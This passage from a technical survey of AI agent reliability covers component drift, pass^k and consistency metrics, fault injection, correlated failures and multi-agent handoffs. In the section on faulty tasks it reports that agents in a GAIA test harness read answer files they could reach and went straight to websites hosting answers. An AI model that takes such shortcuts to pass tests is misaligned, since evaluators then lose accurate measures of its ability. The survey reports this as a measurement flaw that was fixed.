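The choice of quantity matters too, because relative and absolute humidity together almost determine the air temperature through a nonlinear physical formula. Both models had these two inputs, so much of their disagreement may come from fitting linear models to a nonlinear relation. A model with the correct formula might have removed most of the disagreement.

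The experiment also did not test ordinary retraining. The two models used different sensors, and fitting the same linear model to the same data twice gives the same answer. Žliobaitė's stricter definition of an admissible realisation requires the same stated training protocol, and the two models meet it only if that protocol leaves the choice of sensors open.

Language models can also give different answers from one version to the next. Camuffo and colleagues asked six models to choose the better of two business descriptions, 20 times each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the first description in 15% of its answers, and the later Claude Sonnet 4 chose it in 80%. A researcher who replaced one with the other would have reached the opposite conclusion about which description was better. However, the question had no correct answer, so the models' accuracy could not be compared, and the result does not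 show that equally accurate models disagree.

It follows from the arithmetic that equally accurate models can give different results, but how much typical retrained models disagree has to be measured for each application. Žliobaitė recommends training several admissible versions, reporting how far they differ and, among models of similar accuracy, preferring those that agree more closely. Versions that agree can still all be wrong, as can repeated weighings on a miscalibrated scale.

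### Separate drift in an agent's parts

An agent depends on parts that different people update at different times. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse, and Fortune (2026) reported that several had cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The API had not changed, so an audit set sent through it would have missed all three.

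On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. The changes lasted 34, 15 and 4 days respectively and affected different groups of users, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline.

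Testing failed to catch each problem for a different reason. Tests of the lower reasoning setting had shown only a slight loss of quality, which the company accepted in exchange for speed. The second fault appeared only after an hour of inactivity, so an audit set of fresh tasks could not trigger it. Several weeks of tests found no harm from the short-answer instruction, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop.

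Written instructions can also become outdated while their text stays the same. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) examines rule files, which tell coding agents how to work in a particular repository. If the rules aren't updated when the code changes, the agent follows wrong instructions. The study tested whether language models could find 47 such outdated statements. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found about half of them per run, and nine runs with three models all missed the same 12. Sonnet 5.5 found 80% of the errors that the researcher had planted, so a test using only planted errors would have overstated its ability to find real ones.

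Version records make it possible to tell which part has changed, and a separate check for each part shows whether the change matters:

| Part | Version record | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Supplier, version and date | Audit set without tools |
| Prompts and settings | Saved copy of each | Same tasks with the previous copy |
| Tools | Software version and format of results | Fixed calls with known results |
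| Retrieved documents | Dated copy of the collection | Questions with known source passages |
| Memory | Saved copy before each test | Same tasks with the saved memory and with none |
| Websites | Saved copy of the pages | Same tasks on the saved and live pages |

Checking each part separately can miss faults that arise only when parts work together. According to Anthropic, an instruction to keep answers short hurt code quality when combined with other prompt changes. A team therefore needs to run complete tasks as well, once with the saved version of every part it controls and once with the live versions. If only the live versions do worse than before, the team can restore the saved parts one at a time until the score recovers, or in groups if no single part accounts for the drop. If both do worse, the likely cause is something the team could not freeze, such as the hosted model or a hosted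 grader.

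## Consistency and robustness of agents over repeated runs

A team that reruns complete tasks to look for drift also learns how much an agent's results vary when nothing has changed. An average score hides this variation. Suppose two customer-service agents each succeed in 90% of their attempts. One always solves the same 90% of tasks, while the other has an independent 90% chance of success on every attempt. If both attempt each task five times, the first succeeds all five times on 90% of the tasks, and the second does so on about 59% ($0.9^5$).

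If an agent fails the same tasks on every run, a company can identify those tasks and send them to a person. It can't do that with an agent whose failures vary from run to run, because that agent could fail on any task, but a second attempt will usually work if somebody notices the failure.

The two agents do equally well on varied work. Each has a 59% chance of getting all five tasks right when given five different ones chosen at random from a large pool. The difference between them matters when the same kind of request comes back, because two customers with the same claim to a refund expect the same answer.

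### Success on every attempt

Two scores separate these agents. If $p_t$ is the chance that one attempt at task $t$ succeeds, then over $T$ tasks

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[1-(1-p_t)^k\bigr], \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t^{\,k}.$$

Pass@$k$ is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and pass$^k$ is the chance that all of them do. With five independent attempts, pass@5 is 90% for a steady agent that always solves the same 90% of tasks, and 99.999% for an erratic agent that has a 90% chance of solving any task on each attempt. For an average success rate $a$, pass$^k$ ranges from $a^k$, when the agent has the same chance of success on every task, to $a$, when it always solves or always fails each task.

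*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores on Thinkingbox, a simulated workplace built mainly at Microsoft for the study. It has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consultancy. The agent talks to a simulated user, who reveals some details only when asked, and uses tools that change records in a database. A program then checks the records, and an attempt passes only if every check passes, so an agent that makes the right refund but also alters another customer's order fails. Thirty tasks also have checks on the agent's final message.

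Li and colleagues gave 18 models 20 attempts at each task, starting every attempt from a fresh copy of the database. The table shows the results they highlight for three of the models.

| Model | Average success per attempt | At least one success in 20 | All 20 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | – | 47.53% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | – | 17.60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% |

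Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by nine points on single attempts, but by 30 points on the share of tasks passed on all 20 attempts. If Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of passing each attempt on every task, it would pass all 20 on only 0.03% of tasks, so its results look much more like the steady agent's. Qwen is closer to the erratic agent. It always solved about 11% of the tasks, never solved another 11%, and succeeded in about half its attempts on the remaining 78%.

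Qwen's 89% cannot be used to estimate what a company could get by letting the agent retry. Many failed attempts in Thinkingbox ended cleanly after valid actions that changed records, so a company could not tell from the agent's reply or from error messages that a retry was needed. Outside the test, a retry would also start from the database that the failed attempt had altered.

The simulated user's replies can also vary between attempts, so some of the variation in results comes from the test rather than the agent. The 20 attempts alone don't show how much.

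### Twelve metrics from safety engineering

Pass$^k$ measures only whether the agent succeeds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a wider set of twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The metrics are based on four concerns that recur in the safety standards of aviation, nuclear power, cars, railways and process control.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
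|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Agreement on success or failure between runs of a task |
| Consistency | Action mix | Agreement on how often the agent takes each type of action |
| Consistency | Action order | Agreement on the sequence of actions |
| Consistency | Resources | Steadiness of cost, time and number of calls |
| Robustness | Fault | Accuracy kept when tools fail |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy kept when data formats and tool interfaces change |
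| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy kept when the instructions have different wording |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the expected calibration error |
| Predictability | Discrimination | AUROC of the agent's stated confidence |
| Predictability | Brier | 1 minus the Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of runs that break no rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of violations |

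None of these metrics measures system reliability in the engineering sense, which is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period. Rabanser and colleagues explain that this probability requires an agreed definition of failure, a known distribution of demands and stated operating conditions, none of which agents have so far. They offer the metrics as measures researchers can compute in the meantime.

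### How the consistency scores work

For outcome consistency, let $\hat p_t$ be the share of the $K$ runs of task $t$ that succeed. The score of that task is

$$c_t = (2\hat p_t - 1)^2,$$

and the agent's outcome consistency is the average of these scores over all tasks.

A task scores 1 if all its runs agree and 0 if they split evenly. With few runs, however, chance agreement raises the score. If the true success rate is $p$, the expected score is

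$$(2p-1)^2 + \frac{4p(1-p)}{K}.$$

An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run should score 0, but with five runs its expected score is 0.2. The erratic agent's expected score is 0.71 instead of 0.64. To correct this bias, an analyst can replace the observed average $C$ with $(KC-1)/(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of runs. Without the correction, scores based on different numbers of runs are not comparable.

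An agent that always fails also scores 1 on outcome consistency. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results online, the agent with the lowest accuracy (16.7%) has the fifth-highest outcome consistency among 15 agents, at 0.80. This metric is only partly independent of raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. At accuracy $a$, outcome consistency cannot fall below $(2a-1)^2$, which is 0.44 for that agent and 0 for one that succeeds half the time.

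The preprint used a different formula, which gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so the score was the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. Four readers independently reported the mistake. The 30% to 75% range in the researchers' announcement, AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, comes from the old formula and is not comparable with later scores.

Trajectory consistency compares the actions in every pair of runs, $i$ and $j$, of the same task:

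$$C_{\text{traj}}^{d} = 1 - \overline{\mathrm{JSD}(q_i, q_j)}, \qquad C_{\text{traj}}^{s} = 1 - \overline{\left(\frac{d(a_i, a_j)}{\max(|a_i|, |a_j|)}\right)}.$$

The bars denote averages over pairs and tasks. In the first formula, $q$ lists how often each type of action occurs in a run, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical lists and larger for lists that differ more. In the second, $d$ is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one action sequence into the other.

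Suppose an agent handles a refund twice, taking the same five different actions each time. In the first run it looks up the customer and then immediately the order, and in the second it reverses these two lookups. Both runs have the same mix of actions, so $C_{\text{traj}}^{d}$ is 1. Swapping two neighbouring actions takes two substitutions, so $C_{\text{traj}}^{s}$ is $1 - 2/5 = 0.6$.

The score also depends on how it is calculated. The paper's formula uses the divergence, while Princeton's *Methodology*, an online description from March 2026, uses the square root of the divergence and compares only successful runs. A divergence of 0.04 gives a score of 0.96 with the paper's formula and 0.80 with the square root.

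Resource consistency is $e^{-v}$, where $v$ is the standard deviation of a resource divided by its mean, averaged over resources such as cost and time. If the standard deviation averages 20% of the mean, the score is 0.82. The overall consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, trajectories and resources.

### Robustness, safety and the overall average

Each robustness metric divides the accuracy under altered conditions by the accuracy under normal ones:

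$$R = \min\left(\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{altered}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{normal}}},\; 1\right).$$

If accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when users reword their requests, prompt robustness is 72/80, or 0.9. The ratio is capped at 1, which hides improvements. The cap also lowers the expected score of an agent that rewording doesn't affect, because chance drops in accuracy reduce the score but chance gains can't raise it above 1.

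The safety score combines compliance, $S_{\text{comp}}$, and harm, $S_{\text{harm}}$:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{Saf}} = 1 - (1 - S_{\text{comp}})(1 - S_{\text{harm}}).$$

The product is the share of runs with a violation times the average severity of the worst violation in each of those runs. Low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

The overall score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, with predictability measured by the Brier metric alone. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because the failures that matter are rare and severe. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look good in an average. They want users to treat safety as a hard constraint instead.

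Reporting safety separately solves only part of this problem, since the safety score is an average. An agent with high-severity violations in 1% of runs and one with low-severity violations in 4% both score 0.99. A user who sets a limit therefore needs to look at the frequency and severity of violations separately. Five runs of a few dozen tasks are also far too few to rule out a rare catastrophe.

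### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

The Princeton team tested 15 models, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 assistant tasks that involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent serves a simulated airline customer under company rules. The team used 26 of its 50 airline tasks.

According to the paper, each agent ran every task five times, with the temperature set to zero where the provider allowed it. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task. In other runs, a program changed the format of data and tool interfaces, or injected faults into calls with a probability of 0.2. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

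The next table gives the range across all 15 agents on the tracker's main leaderboard. The last two columns come from two of the tracker's single-model τ-bench pages, Princeton's *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5*.

| Metric | Range, 15 agents | GPT-5.2, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17–80% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55–0.87 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Action mix | 0.77–0.90 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
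| Action order | 0.58–0.78 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Resources | 0.68–0.81 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Fault robustness | 0.81–1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Environment robustness | 0.82–1.00 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.76–0.96 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.36–0.93 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.54–0.75 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Brier | 0.43–0.84 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Compliance | 0.67–0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Harm | 0.39–0.88 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
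| Overall reliability | 0.69–0.87 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on their scales. Accuracy can start near 0, while reliability is an average that includes robustness scores, which are close to 1 for nearly every agent, so it has little room to move. From the weakest to the strongest agent on the leaderboard, accuracy covers 76% of the distance to a perfect score, and reliability covers 58%. Reliability still lags, but by less than it appears to in the raw figures. The six most reliable agents are also the six most accurate.

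All 15 agents were more consistent across runs in which actions they took than in the order they took them. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Consistent failure could also contribute, since repeatedly failing the same task raises the outcome consistency score.

On the individual pages, GPT-5.5's accuracy is 79.5%, which matches 62 successes in 78 attempts, or 26 tasks with three runs each. The paper's five runs per task would make 130 attempts, and no whole number of successes in 130 gives 79.5%. The accuracy, compliance and outcome scores of both models also fit three runs. With three runs, a coin-flip agent's expected outcome score is 0.33.

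Each task then scores either 1 or one-ninth, so GPT-5.5's runs all agreed on 21 tasks and GPT-5.2's on 20. A difference of one task is no evidence that one model is more consistent. But the same figures imply that GPT-5.5 solved 18 or 19 of the 26 tasks in all three runs, while GPT-5.2 solved only 12 or 13. GPT-5.2 also failed seven or eight tasks in all three runs, and these raise its consistency score as much as the tasks it solved every time.

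Accuracy estimates from 26 tasks are also rough. The choice of tasks gives GPT-5.5's accuracy a standard uncertainty of about seven percentage points, and repeating the same 26 tasks more times would hardly reduce it.

### Better calibration, weak warnings

Calibration improved clearly in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stagnated or got worse on GAIA, so users can better estimate how often an agent will fail on GAIA tasks but can't better predict which ones it will fail.

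Some of the gain in calibration could come from higher accuracy alone. If an agent always states 85% confidence, its calibration error falls from 57 points to 6 when its success rate rises from 28% to 79%. Testing recent and older models on tasks they solve equally often would help separate this effect from improvements in the confidence estimates themselves.

The Brier metric needs a baseline as well. An agent that always states 50% confidence scores 0.75, and nine of the 15 agents on the leaderboard score lower. GPT-5.5 scores 0.844 on τ-bench, but it would score 0.837 if it always stated its own success rate of 79.5%.

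### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

The τ-bench results cover only 26 of 50 tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues compared results on the 26 sound tasks with results on all 50. Accuracy was higher on the sound tasks for all agents, and predictability and safety were better for nearly all. Calibration improved most, but the paper reports this improvement only in a chart, without a number.

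Wrong answer keys, like a grader's mistakes, make a well-calibrated agent look overconfident. If an agent solves 90% of tasks and always states 90% confidence, ten wrong keys among the 50 tasks would produce a calibration error of 0.18. Removing those ten tasks would eliminate the error.

Removing the faulty tasks did not reliably improve consistency, possibly because of how the formula scores them. A faulty answer key rejects the same correct solution in every run, so the task looks like a consistent failure and scores 1 for consistency. If 10 of 50 tasks had such keys, the erratic agent's expected outcome consistency would rise from 0.71 to 0.77.

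The team also found faults in its GAIA harness. The answers were in a file that the agent could reach, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and agents often went straight to websites that host the answers. A missing software import also made the agent fail every task with an Excel file. The team has fixed these problems. In the old scores, leaked answers would make an agent look more accurate, while the missing import would make it look less accurate and more consistent.

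### Rewording that changes the task

Prompt robustness varied more between models than expected, given how well the agents seemed to cope with technical failures. The drops were larger on GAIA than on τ-bench. In τ-bench, a misread request still leads to one of a few possible tool calls, but on the open web it can send the agent on a completely different search.

The metric assumes that a paraphrase is as hard as the original. One example in the paper paraphrases a question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands as a question about the population of Paris. This removes two reasoning steps and makes the task easier. Other paraphrases might omit a detail and make the task harder. The score is capped at 1, but easier paraphrases can still offset real losses elsewhere in the average.

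### Faults that an agent can and cannot see

Fault robustness was close to 1 for most agents, but they received far fewer faults than the fault probability of 0.2 suggests. In the published pseudocode, the program that injects faults makes up to three recovery attempts of its own before passing a fault to the agent. These attempts succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All three fail in $0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 10.5\%$ of cases, so the agent receives a fault in only about 2.1% of its calls.

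In a task with ten calls, the chance of at least one fault reaching the agent is 19%. An agent that failed whenever this happened would still score about 0.81, which is also the lowest value on the leaderboard. A score near 1 is therefore weak evidence that an agent can recover from faults.

Most of the injected faults, such as timeouts and server errors, were also easy to notice. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) separates faults that produce an error message from faults that an agent has to infer, such as a tool that returns a wrong value of the right type. The study also shows that injected faults may not always occur, which weakens the test. Two of its faults targeted one tool, chosen from the task's known solution, but occurred in only 71% and 74% of trials because in the others the agent never called that tool at the right point.

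*AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent configurations, with ten trials for each type of fault, and its results suggest that agents handle visible faults better than less visible ones. On average, the agents passed 92% of trials in which a tool failed to execute properly, but only 48% of those in which the tool returned bad data. They used fairly small or old models such as GPT-4.1 mini, so current agents may do better on both.

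AgentChaos (2026), a tool by Tan, Sun and colleagues, changes the replies an agent receives from its language model rather than those from its tools. It intercepts network traffic, so testers don't have to modify the agent. The team tried 65 kinds of fault on five agent systems with four language models. All five systems performed worse, and their success rate on a single attempt fell by up to about 50 percentage points.

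A truncated or empty reply can do more damage than a more severe fault, such as an outright error, because the agent carries on with whatever it received. Truncated replies were also the hardest faults to diagnose afterwards, with an accuracy of 4.3%. The five systems ranked in the same order whichever language model they used, so their design seems to affect robustness independently of the model. Faults that persisted throughout a run cancelled the advantage of the better designs.

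Other faults are also hard to diagnose. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) presents AgentChaosBench, a separate benchmark despite its similar name. It contains 275 records of agent runs, most with one of ten types of injected fault. The best language model tested, DeepSeek-v4-pro, identified the right type in 24.8% of cases.

A drop of 50 points and a robustness score near 1 don't contradict each other, because each depends on which faults the testers chose and how often they occurred. To estimate losses in real use, a test needs a realistic mix of faults. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) bases its mix on incidents in 1,774 software repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It also distinguishes permanent, transient and intermittent faults. Reported incidents may still under-represent faults that users don't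 notice.

### Objections to the metrics

Rabanser and colleagues point out that two agents with equal accuracy can fail in quite different ways, as the steady and erratic agents do, which is a reason to measure reliability separately. Some would say this is unnecessary because a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues agree that an agent that always succeeds is automatically consistent and can be perfectly calibrated by always stating full confidence, but they note that current agents are far from always succeeding.

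The reply holds for the accuracies in the study, but the objection is stronger at higher accuracy. At 80% accuracy, outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, while at 95% it is at least 0.81. Succeeding repeatedly requires even higher accuracy. An agent with the same chance of success on every task needs a 99.5% success rate per attempt to have a 90% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row.

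Varied behaviour can also be desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is not much use, and an agent that knows several routes to a solution may cope better when one is blocked. The Princeton team says users can leave out trajectory consistency where they value variety. It makes up only a ninth of the overall score, so leaving it out usually changes the score little. But a ninth may be too little weight where auditors have to check an agent's procedure.

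Rabanser and colleagues accept the criticism that the weights are subjective. The weights can determine which agent ranks first. The top agent on the leaderboard beats the runner-up by 0.87 to 0.86 because its predictability is higher, at 0.84 against 0.80. The runner-up is slightly better on both consistency and robustness, so a company that ignores stated confidence would probably choose it instead. The team advises users to look at the individual metrics that matter for their application.

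The safety scores depend on GPT-4o, which checks the record of each run for violations. The team acknowledges that such a judge has its own reliability problems and plans to have people validate the scores. The conversion of the judge's ratings is also questionable, because its instructions describe errors rated 6 to 8 out of 10, such as exposing personal data, as high severity, but the metric counts them as medium and gives them half the weight.

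Even with this lenient conversion, nine of the 15 agents have a harm score below 0.5. The average severity of their violations is therefore above medium, which is possible only if some are in the highest category. The paper describes most violations as low to moderate in severity. That may be true, but a company deciding whether to let an agent issue refunds would want to read the records of the severe ones.

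## How errors accumulate across steps and components

An agent that gets nearly every step right can still fail often, because a long task gives it many chances to go wrong. Reliability engineers call a system that needs all of its parts a series system. If part $i$ works with probability $p_i$ and the parts fail independently, the probability that the whole system works is

$$R = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n.$$

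Twenty steps that each succeed 99% of the time give 82%, and a hundred such steps give 37%.

### What the product assumes

The rule assumes that the task needs every step, that nothing repairs a failed step, and that steps fail independently. If only 15 of the 20 steps matter to the result, the figure rises from 82% to 86%.

Repairs make a larger difference. Suppose a checker catches 90% of failed steps and the agent retries each caught step once, with the usual 99% chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability $0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.9 \times 0.99 = 0.9989$, and the whole task succeeds 98% of the time. However, a step that failed because the instructions were ambiguous will probably fail again. If only half of the retries work, the task succeeds about 90% of the time. Retrying can also do harm, for example if the agent pays the same refund twice.

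If step failures are not independent, the task's success rate depends on how often they occur in the same run. Suppose a task requires 20 steps, each with a 99% success rate. If the only failure is an expired password that breaks all 20 steps in 1% of runs, the task succeeds 99% of the time. If no two steps ever fail in the same run, it succeeds 80% of the time. Multiplying the step success rates, which assumes independence, gives 82%, near the bottom of the possible range.

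Multiplying the steps' success rates can give the exact probability that every step succeeds, even when the steps are dependent, if each rate is measured in runs where all the earlier steps succeeded. Component scores are seldom measured this way, because developers usually test each component separately on its own set of inputs.

### Common-cause failure

Backups follow a different rule, because a redundant system fails only if all of its parts fail. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and do so independently, they both miss only 1%. If each misses a share $p$ and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, then

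$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they jointly miss 5.5%. The second checker then catches only 45% of the errors that got past the first, instead of the 90% it would catch if their misses were independent.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several parts meant to back each other up, such as a flood that stops both the main pump and the spare. Two language-model checkers can share a cause if they run the same model, read the same outdated document or receive the same misleading summary. Adding more copies of a model does not solve this. If every copy accepts the same 5% of errors as correct, a hundred copies will still miss those errors.

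Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured how often agents fail together. Their preregistered experiment had 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another. A fixed program that used no language model checked whether each agent kept to its contract, a list of rules for its behaviour. When both agents ran Mistral Small 24B, both failed in 90% of the missions in which at least one did.

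Each agent passed about 61% of missions, and the correlation between their failures was 0.916. By the formula above, both fail in 37% of missions ($0.39^2 + 0.916 \times 0.39 \times 0.61 = 0.37$), compared with 15% if their failures were independent.

Two agents that share a model may also fail together because the first passes on bad work or because the mission is hard for any agent. To test whether the shared model mattered, Bhardwaj and colleagues also paired different models. This significantly reduced the association in the two-agent handoff and in two other arrangements, so sharing a model accounts for part of it. Choosing the different model from another vendor made no significant further difference. Correlations in the study ranged from 0.58 to 0.92, so using different models does not ensure that failures are close to independent.

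Such correlations are hard to compare when agents fail at different rates. If one agent fails 10% of missions and another 40%, their correlation cannot exceed 0.41, even if the better agent fails only when the other does. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that this effect can change which of two conditions appears more dependent. They recommend also reporting the odds ratio, which doesn't have this limit.

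### Bounds that allow for dependence

An analyst who knows only the success rates of $m$ components can still limit the probability that all of them succeed:

$$\max\Bigl(0,\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i - (m-1)\Bigr) \le P(\text{all succeed}) \le \min_i p_i.$$

The bounds are 80% to 99% for the 20 steps at 99%, and 0% to 75% for four components at 75%. They are therefore informative when every component is very reliable, but of little use for most current agents.

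Bhardwaj and colleagues narrow the range by adding data on how often components succeed together. Their method searches for the joint distribution that agrees with the data and gives the lowest probability that every component succeeds. This is a linear programme, which a computer can solve exactly when there are few components.

If three agents each pass 61% of missions, and the results of every pair have a correlation of 0.916, any two of them will both pass 59% of missions.

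| What the analyst uses | All three pass | At least two pass |
|---|---|---|
| Individual rates, assuming independence | 23% | 66% |
| Individual rates only | 0–61% | 42–92% |
| Individual rates and pairs | 57–59% | 59–63% |

Assuming that failures are independent makes the estimated reliability far too low for a series system and too high for a majority vote. The vote was supposed to improve on a single agent's 61% reliability, but at this correlation it could do slightly worse. Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate the problem with a vote that fails in about 37% of missions, the most favourable case these figures allow.

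Real data also have sampling error, so the method puts a confidence interval around each measured rate and takes the worst case over all of them. In one four-stage dataset, the guaranteed success rate was 24.6% with data on single stages and pairs, and rose to 41.2% with data on groups of three. The guarantee assumes the missions are independent draws from one population, and it does not apply to a new model, another mix of missions or a different arrangement of agents.

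Engineers often fit a standard model of dependence instead, which gives a single estimate, but that estimate can be wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues construct two distributions with identical success rates for each of three components and for every pair, yet all three components succeed together 39.2% of the time in the first and 33.0% in the second. Software based on the first distribution will report about 39% for both, and when the second is correct, more data will only narrow the interval around the wrong number. A team that can run the complete pipeline avoids this problem by counting how often it succeeds.

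### Delegation without new information

Companies often divide a job between a planner, a worker and a reviewer in the hope of fewer mistakes. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove a limit on what this can achieve. Let $E$ be all the information that enters the system from outside, such as the request, retrieved documents and tool results. Let $A$ be the final action, $Y$ the right answer and $\ell$ the loss from a mistake. Then

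$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(A,Y)] \ge V(E;\ell),$$

where $V$ is the lowest expected loss that any decision maker could achieve with $E$.

The agents work out their messages from $E$ and from random choices that contain no further information about the answer. One decision maker with all of $E$ could do the same work, and so can always do at least as well. The formal proof also assumes that messages never flow in a circle, but a conversation with a fixed number of rounds meets this assumption when redrawn as a longer chain.

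The theorem doesn't predict that one real agent will beat a real team, because it assumes that the single decision maker uses its information perfectly, and no language model does. A reviewer may catch an arithmetic slip even though it has the same numbers as the worker, and several agents may each read part of a document that is too long for one. Ao and colleagues note that reasoning models can improve by spending more computation on the same evidence, which would be impossible if they already used that evidence perfectly.

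The limit also moves when a reviewer obtains new evidence, for instance by running the worker's code, but not when it only rereads the worker's summary. A fair test of whether an arrangement of agents helps must give each arrangement the same outside information and the same room for messages to the final agent. Otherwise a team may win because it ran more searches.

### What a handoff loses

Ao and colleagues also calculate what a message costs. For a chain of messages $M_0, M_1, \ldots, M_L$, the total increase in the best achievable log loss is

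$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} I(Y;\, M_{l-1} \mid M_l).$$

Each term is the information about the right answer that one message contained but nobody can recover from the next. No term can be negative, so losses add up along the chain. For the Brier score, the loss is the average squared change in the probabilities.

Suppose an agent identifies which order to refund. It is 95% sure in half of the cases and 65% sure in the other half, and its confidence is well calibrated. If it reports "probably the right order" each time, the next agent can only assume the average, 80%. Each probability has moved by 0.15, so the Brier score worsens by $0.15^2 = 0.0225$.

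Losing the original probabilities matters when someone must decide which cases to review. Ao and colleagues prove that the best rule is to send a case to a person when the expected loss from automation exceeds the loss from review. Suppose a wrong refund costs \$100 and a review, which always finds the right order, costs \$10. With the original probabilities, the company would process the 95% cases automatically at an expected cost of \$5 each and review the others, for an average of \$7.50 per case. With only the vague message, every case has an expected cost of \$20 if automated, so the company would review them all at \$10 each.

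In an experiment by Ao and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini answered 90.7% of 200 multiple-choice questions correctly when it worked alone. Chains of two, three and five agents scored 41.2%, 43.5% and 22.5%, and guessing would score 25%. The test was harsh because only the first agent in each chain saw the question, and in the three-agent chain that agent was told to analyse the question without answering it. Most real pipelines let later agents see the original request.

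On 50 of the questions, a three-agent chain scored 58.1% when the agents passed on prose and 75.2% when they passed on a probability for each option. Passing on probabilities may have helped, but in that version the first agent also had to assess the answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the message format.

Outside information helped only when the model did not already know it. Access to Wikipedia did not improve on the 90.7%, but a lookup tool raised accuracy on questions about fictional entities from 24.3% to 82.7%.

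Teams of agents can also fail to combine the information they have. HiddenBench, the benchmark in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, has 65 tasks that spread the relevant facts over several agents. Across 15 models, the teams solved 30.1% of the tasks, while single agents that had all the facts solved 80.7%.

### Errors that trigger other errors

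One component's mistakes can cause another's, but a single correlation doesn't show whether they do. In a self-driving car, a detector finds pedestrians in each camera image and a tracker follows them from image to image. If the detector briefly misses someone, the tracker may lose them too. In 2024, Fenglian Pan and colleagues proposed an event-triggering model for such perception systems, in which an error in one module raises the failure rate of another.

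A simple model of this kind gives module $j$ the hazard

$$\lambda_j(t) = \mu_j + \sum_i \sum_{t_{i,n} < t} \alpha_{ij}\, e^{-(t - t_{i,n})/\tau}.$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the module's own failure rate, $t_{i,n}$ is the time of the $n$th error in module $i$, $\alpha_{ij}$ is the jump that such an error causes, and $\tau$ sets how quickly the effect fades.

Suppose the tracker makes 0.1 errors an hour on its own. Each detector error raises the tracker's error rate by 6 an hour, and this effect fades with a time constant of one minute. One detector error then causes $6/60 = 0.1$ extra tracker errors on average. If the detector makes two errors an hour, the tracker makes 0.3 in total, and two-thirds of them start in the detector. A test that feeds the tracker perfect detections would find only 0.1 errors an hour, and engineers who tried to fix the tracker alone would be working on the smaller source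 of errors.

Fitting the model requires the time of every error in every module. Shared causes can also distort the fit. Heavy rain makes both modules worse at once, which can look as if errors in one were triggering errors in the other, so the record needs to include the weather.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends using triggering models for field records in which failures depend on one another. It also describes an error that passes through three components, none of which appears to have failed by itself. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

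### Constant hazard and task length

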